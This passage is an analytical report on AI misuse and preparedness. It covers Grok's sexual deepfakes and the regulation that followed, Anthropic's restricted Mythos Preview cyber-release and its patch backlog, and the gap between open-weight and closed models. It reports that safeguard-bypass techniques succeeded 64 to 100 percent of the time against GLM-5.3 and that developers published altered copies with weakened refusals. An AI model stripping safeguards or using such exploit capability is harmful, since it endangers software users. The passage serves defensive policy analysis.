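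Grok's image tool was a closed service, so xAI could have blocked these requests from the start. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of images sexualising children at 23,000 or more. By then X had filed three of the annual risk reports that European law requires of very large platforms, and none mentioned Grok.

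Regulators reacted within days. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission called the images illegal and ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year. When Reuters asked about the images, X's representatives dismissed the criticism as media lies (UNN, *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X*). At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, 2026, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*).

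That same month, according to Ofcom, xAI stopped people from using the separate Grok app and website to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Ofcom had no power to investigate that service because Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots, but it had raised the matter with xAI. After the change, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, as CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* noted in October.

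The formal proceedings have taken much longer. In October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence but not yet decided whether X had broken the law, and X will be able to respond to any provisional finding against it. The European investigation was also undecided on 3 December. The only fines so far under the European platform law, against X in December 2025 and against the shopping site Temu, were not about Grok.

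### Britain and the European Union

British law had covered fabricated child abuse images for decades. The Protection of Children Act 1978 applies to "pseudo-photographs" of children, and a 2009 act covers cartoons and other unrealistic images. But only in February 2025, about 30 months after Stable Diffusion's release, did the government announce a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse material. In March 2026 the bill creating the offence was still in the House of Lords, although IWF expected it to become law within weeks. That September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

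European law had treated deepfakes mainly as a matter of privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews that this left a "lacuna". The Grok episode prompted legislators to fill this gap through a revision of the EU's AI Act that was already under way. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, operate or use an AI system in the EU to generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Providers must also build in adequate safeguards before offering a system there (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

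Europe's ban came 51 months after Stable Diffusion's release but only about 11 months after Grok added picture editing. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it, since X already had duties under existing law that regulators have yet to enforce. She has a point about X, but those duties apply to platforms. The ban adds something by also covering nudify sites that run their own generators, which are not social networks.

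### What has changed, and what has not

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online on the day the EU ban began. The exception was a site under Estonian law. The sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, about 6 million of them from the EU, so even perfect enforcement in Europe would leave most of their audience. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the act, and that eleven other countries had only temporary ones. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify apps off their services. In the United States, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites within a day or so of gaining its powers. It is too early to judge the EU ban's eventual effect.

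App bans also do not cover the sites where developers share models, the largest of which is Hugging Face. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools there, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. AI Forensics then set up a decoy tool that recorded requests but produced no images. It received more than a thousand requests in a week. Nearly three-quarters were sexual, and 83 percent of those asked it to undress the person in an uploaded photograph. Hugging Face's rules forbid this, but only 3 percent of the tools that AI Forensics audited checked their own output.

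Defenders of open source reply that hosting software is different from running a nudify service, and that the same reasoning would make any cloud provider responsible for what its customers do. This argument is stronger when Hugging Face only stores a general-purpose model than when it runs a tool on its own computers, where it could require a filter much as OpenAI does.

Of these measures, only the planned British offence of possessing an abuse generator would cover copies that people have already downloaded, and police would still have to find the file on somebody's device. A general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion would presumably stay legal, although someone with a copy could train another abusive version from it.

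### Speech and over-removal

Some objections concern free speech. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, but thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. Banning a tool is a problem because the same editing software has many lawful uses. The Take It Down Act avoids much of this problem because its criminal offence covers a particular image of an identifiable person and excludes matters of public concern.

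The act's removal rule is more open to abuse. A person who wants an image removed has to give a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a short statement that the image is nonconsensual, but no proof. Platforms risk a large fine if they keep an illegal image and lose only one post if they delete a lawful one, so cautious companies will delete doubtful cases, including some satire or news. However, a sexual image can spread widely within hours, and a wrongly deleted picture can be restored, which seems a good enough reason for a short deadline when an image is plainly sexual. Ofcom instead judges whether a platform's systems are adequate, without telling it which posts to remove, though the prospect of a fine of 10 percent of revenue may also encourage caution.

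Others argue that a wholly synthetic image of abuse has no victim, and a US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of such an image. The IWF responds that offenders often train their models on photographs of real abuse and that its analysts keep finding new images of children they recognise. Police also lose time working out whether the child in a picture is real and needs rescuing.

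### The five dates

| | Open image models | Grok's picture editing |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted capability | April 2022, with DALL-E 2 | Before late December 2025, inside xAI |
| General availability | 22 August 2022 | Late December 2025 |
| First misuse | August 2022, with the leaked copy | By early January 2026 |
| Defence in place | None that works on downloaded copies | Restrictions from January 2026, incomplete |
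| Rule in force | US offence from 19 May 2025 and platform duties from 19 May 2026; EU ban from 2 December 2026 | Platform laws already applied to X; EU ban from 2 December 2026 |

The preparation time for open image models was about four and a half months, and their exposure window has been open for more than four years. At xAI, the managers who had opened an exposure window narrowed it within weeks, before any regulator had reached a decision.

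## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, a restricted release to give defenders time

xAI restricted Grok's picture editing only after people had misused it. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to act before the misuse began. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. It gave access to companies and open-source maintainers responsible for widely used programs, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar model. This was a deliberate attempt to lengthen the preparation time.

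### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the scheme on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

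By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most servers run, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the day of the announcement.

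Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them on a less capable model. Such safeguards are hard to design because finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

Access widened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations |
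| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers |
| 8 October | Open-source maintainers who sign up for free scans |

The June group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The August customers, by contrast, received only the results of scans by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and could not use the model themselves, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The US government interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of American organisations.

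OpenAI ran a parallel programme, Daybreak. On 30 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that selected defenders would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May outside tests suggested the model was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. On that evidence, a rival had caught up within about five weeks of the Mythos announcement. Defenders kept their advantage because OpenAI restricted its model too, but that advantage now depended on two companies' decisions.

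Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after Project Glasswing was announced. A developer of open-weight models could end defenders' preparation time sooner by releasing such a model, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI did.

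### From a finding to a fix

One of Mythos Preview's findings was in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. A finding like this goes through six steps:

1. The model records a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without this check, for instance when they ask for them.
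3. The maintainer gets the report in private. The details normally become public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.
4. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found.
5. The maintainer may also publish an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw.
6. Users install the new version.

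wolfSSL's maintainers had released their patch by 22 May, which left the last step to the makers and owners of the devices.

Anthropic publishes a running count of these steps and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Until the maintainer hears about the flaw, the entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed. The figures cover findings by all Claude models since 1 November 2025, so they do not isolate what Mythos contributed.

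The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
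| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The largest backlog is in review. By November the outside firms had examined 16.8 percent of the candidates, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. If those groups do not overlap, about three-quarters of the candidates had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the firms judged real. The rest include flaws that someone else had already reported and many that Anthropic has not had the capacity to pass on.

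Reports also pile up with the maintainers, who by November had patched 12.4 percent of the flaws reported to them. That was twice the share in May, but the backlog had tripled because Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day between May and November, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if no more reports arrived, and they may never fix some of the minor flaws.

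The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Mythos Preview was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Many reports were still within their 90-day disclosure period. Anthropic could also miss a fix that a maintainer released without an advisory.

In October Anthropic began sending maintainers more unchecked findings through OSS Scanner, a free service that emails AI-written reports to projects that sign up. No one reviews the reports first, because checking had become the bottleneck. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), testers assessed 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues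 or other findings, and one was invalid. The service should shorten the wait for a report, but maintainers now have to do the checking. Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, which excludes those with the worst backlogs.

### What the counts leave out

Glasswing's partners have also repaired flaws in their own products, which the open-source ledger does not cover. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

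Companies can also patch faster than volunteers because they control their own code. In three weeks, Claude Security's customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. The figure of 629 therefore understates how much repair work the new models have made possible. It is harder to say how much of that work is due to Glasswing, and Anthropic has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed in total.

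Other figures make the programme look better than it is. A flaw counts as "patched" once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not users have installed it. The share of reviewed findings that proved real, 94.2 percent in November, includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The firms' severity ratings matched Claude's for 88 percent of 1,868 findings, but of the 302 that Claude rated critical, the highest rating, the firms rated only 170 critical.

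### VulnCheck's criticisms

The security company VulnCheck tracks which software flaws attackers use. Its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Glasswing since April and doubts that it has achieved much. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 ledger entries marked fixed on 2 November, or 0.6 percent of the 37,966 findings.

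That percentage is misleading, since most of the findings had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The 217 fixes are 4.3 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but Anthropic's summary for the same day lists 629 patches. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the summary 421. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. By either count, most reported flaws had no known patch.

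Garrity also pointed out that entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. He took this to mean that findings had waited so long that other people found and fixed the flaws first. But the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding of the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A flaw that someone else had already reported would more likely appear among the 419 withdrawn entries, which also include findings that Anthropic withdrew for other reasons. This answers Garrity's charge, but the duplicates support another complaint, that some maintainers had probably received the same bug twice, because Anthropic found that many of the duplicates were among the flaws it had already reported.

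Garrity's strongest evidence is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities he could attribute to Anthropic from public records. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read the site's database. The low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

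### The curl maintainer's reports

curl is a program for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but weeks passed without the access arriving. In the end somebody else ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May.

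The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour already explained in the documentation and one was an ordinary bug. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but added that curl was only one codebase. Finding anything new in curl was also unusually hard, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

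curl later joined OSS Scanner, and on 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. The maintainers judged five of them to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so mistaken that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 11 percent of the reports were right about a vulnerability, but 91 percent had found something that needed fixing. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the reports as high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

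These results are consistent with the test in which 85 of 97 findings met Anthropic's standard. Those 97 had been rated high or critical, whereas Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low and one as medium. Anthropic had also warned that its reports could overstate severity. An Anthropic researcher did use the scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file.

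Other maintainers have been more enthusiastic. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, engineers don't have to confirm that the flaw is real.

Even accurate reports take time to read, and by autumn faster discovery had overloaded Stenberg's team with them, from Anthropic and many other senders. On 26 October curl stopped handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in private and asked people to report them in public, so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws.

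### Whether withholding bought any time

If cheap public models can find the same flaws as Mythos, attackers already had the capability and withholding Mythos protected nobody. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on the flaws that Anthropic had used as examples. All eight models it tried, including a small one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger on the network run their own code. A small open model also worked out the core of another example, a flaw in OpenBSD.

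AISLE had given the models the relevant code, so they didn't have to search a whole operating system for it, which is much harder. AISLE's *System Over Model* answered this objection by running small models across entire codebases. The models found the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated tests, along with some new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are stronger evidence because nobody could have known in advance where to look.

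But the results vary widely from one flaw to another. One open model that had handled the FreeBSD flaw wrongly classified the faulty OpenBSD code as safe. According to The Decoder, the security company Vidoc found that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time. An attacker with a public model could thus have found some of these flaws but would have had trouble knowing which answers to trust.

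Anthropic acknowledged in May that public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but wrote that they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. An attacker needs an exploit as well as a flaw, so the value of withholding Mythos Preview depends mostly on whether public models are worse at exploitation. The models AISLE tested did propose workable ways to attack the FreeBSD flaw, though none found the trick Mythos had used, and proposing an attack is easier than building one that works.

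Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the public evidence. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, it found that the improvement in writing exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and well past GPT-5.5. The improvement in finding flaws was unclear, because Anthropic and its partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

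Epoch's ranking is hard to reconcile with the tests that put GPT-5.5-Cyber level with Mythos, although GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate version of OpenAI's model. If Epoch is right, Anthropic gained some time against attackers who could not have written an exploit without such a model. It gained much less against skilled attackers, who could find flaws using public models and then write the exploits themselves. The maintainers' backlog also makes this time less useful, since another month of secrecy does little for a project that cannot patch the flaws it already knows about.

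### The dates so far

| | AI that finds and exploits flaws at the level of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| First restricted capability | By March 2026, at Anthropic and its first partners |
| General availability | Anthropic's forecast for other companies' models: December 2026 to June 2027 |
| First misuse | Attackers had exploited two flaws credited to Anthropic by 9 November 2026 |
| Defence in place | 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws patched by 2 November 2026 |
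| Rule in force | None that obliges open-source maintainers to fix a flaw |

The third row is a poor guide to the misuse of AI, because an attacker can exploit a published flaw without such a model. Defenders' preparation time also began on different days. Glasswing's first partners had the model for several weeks before the announcement. curl got its first Mythos report 29 days after the announcement, and the 45 reports from OSS Scanner arrived seven months after it.

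## How far open-weight models lag, and the case of GLM-5.3

Withholding Mythos Preview could protect defenders only until someone published an open-weight model that could do the same work. Researchers have estimated that open-weight models take three to ten months to reach a closed model's level, depending on the models and tests used. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had in April.

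### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method. On a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 scored 51 when it came out on 16 June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, 103 days earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months.

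That figure does not measure how far open models trail the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has already scored 60, and the method cannot calculate a lag for that score until an open model matches it.

Small errors in a score can also change the estimated lag by months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of ability. In its May 2026 data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, it would score below GPT-5, from August 2025, and lag by more than eight months, while at the top it would beat GPT-5.5, released three days after it, and have no lag. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this, since some errors shift every model's score in the same direction.

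In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the leading open models at 3 months, or about 7 points on the index. Its figure for January to May 2026 was 4 months, or 8 points. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points for the later gap, so the lag may not have changed.

### The government measurements

Two government institutes have made their own estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, in areas such as cryptography and taking programs apart to see how they work. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates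 would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck on a network lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

CAISI, the American institute, scores models with a method that psychologists developed for exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI scored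 that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

| Published | Measured by | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
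| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Benchmarks in several fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
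| September 2026 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI earlier estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

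The two institutes also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before its weights came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate how many months the model lags, which is sensible because the estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

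### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the lag differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests its developer chose to report, it matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI used a set of benchmarks, some of them private, that it had committed to before seeing any results. On that full set, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Some public benchmarks have also become so easy that good models get similar scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent of one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can train towards a public test, and its questions may appear in the training data, so a short lag on public tests is weak evidence of a short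 lag on new work.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch found open models about 7 months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, a test of visual reasoning. Home users wait longer, because the best open models need expensive servers. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day an open model comes out. GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind in cyber skills on 16 June. If no other open model had appeared, the lag would have passed 6 months by the end of August.

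CAISI and Epoch used different mixes of cyber tests for GLM-5.3, and neither estimate of its lag is clearly wrong. Anyone deciding how fast to repair software should plan for the shorter lag, because preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early.

### What a few months are worth

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7), which is 1.8 for a lag of 4 months and 2.8 for 7 months. If the best closed model could complete ten-hour tasks, an open model 4 to 7 months behind would manage tasks of between about three and a half and five and a half hours.

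*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that found slightly slower growth, with task length doubling every 5.7 months for models since 2024. It estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5 lagged the closed frontier by 5.7 months, which would mean GLM-5 could do tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

These factors are too small for models released since April 2026, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded that trend. A likely reason is that earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into a complete exploit by themselves. A long attack fails at the first step the model cannot do, so a model that becomes able to do a difficult step can suddenly get much further.

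A model's measured ability also depends on spending. When the same study gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Task length doubles every 5.7 months, so that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker can likewise make up part of an open model's lag by paying for more attempts.

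AISI warned in July that its figure of a 4 to 7 month lag did not predict whether open models would reproduce the April jump. GLM-5.3 largely reproduced it in exploit writing the following month.

### Why followers catch up

Developers behind the frontier have a known target and ever cheaper computing, but cheaper computing helps the leaders too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers afford to train a model of a given ability, and the performance effect gives every developer, including the richest, a better model for the same money.

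Suppose a leading lab spends $100 million on training and a follower spends $10 million, and a dollar buys ten times as much useful computing after two years.

| | Leader, $100 million | Follower, $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 units | 10 units |
| Two years later | 1,000 units | 100 units |

The access effect has brought the follower to the leader's old level, but the performance effect has also improved the leader's capabilities, so the follower is still two years behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first and should share what they learn, while governments prepare for those capabilities to become widely available. Measured lags are far shorter than two years, so real followers must be spending more than a tenth of what leaders spend, gaining efficiency faster than in the example, or taking shortcuts.

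One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. According to a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, models built this way only appear to match the original on selected benchmarks.

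*chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes that. GLM-5.1, which some people allege Z.ai distilled from Opus 4.6, beat that model on a private test of finding and exploiting flaws that human researchers had already discovered. Nobody has proved the distillation, and Z.ai's own further training could also explain the result.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the same base model it used for GLM-5.2 in longer and more varied task environments, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company attributing all of the gains to this extra training. Z.ai announced the new model only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. In principle, anyone with enough money and suitable training tasks could do the same with a downloaded base model. A government's judgment that an open model is safe on its release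 day therefore applies only to the version it tested.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a safety evaluation with vetted security partners during the delay. Z.ai then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model.

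Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals. Within days of the launch, several developers published altered copies with weaker refusals.

In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past even the unaltered model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

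GLM-5.3's weights became public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and less than three months after the company's forecast of 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders little extra time, since open-source maintainers needed about that long to patch a single serious flaw.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview compared

The closest comparison uses ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference small enough to be chance.

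Z.ai's own results are consistent with this. The company reported a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which counts partial as well as complete exploits. CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2, although the testing set-ups may have differed. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing exploits as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

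Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model, however. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 78 percent on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5 percent to 83.8, but a high score there does not mean that a model will find many new flaws. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes that yielded only nine confirmed zero-days after people checked them.

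Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. One researcher spent less than an hour directing the model. In about a day of work, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of the model's, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

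### Four objections

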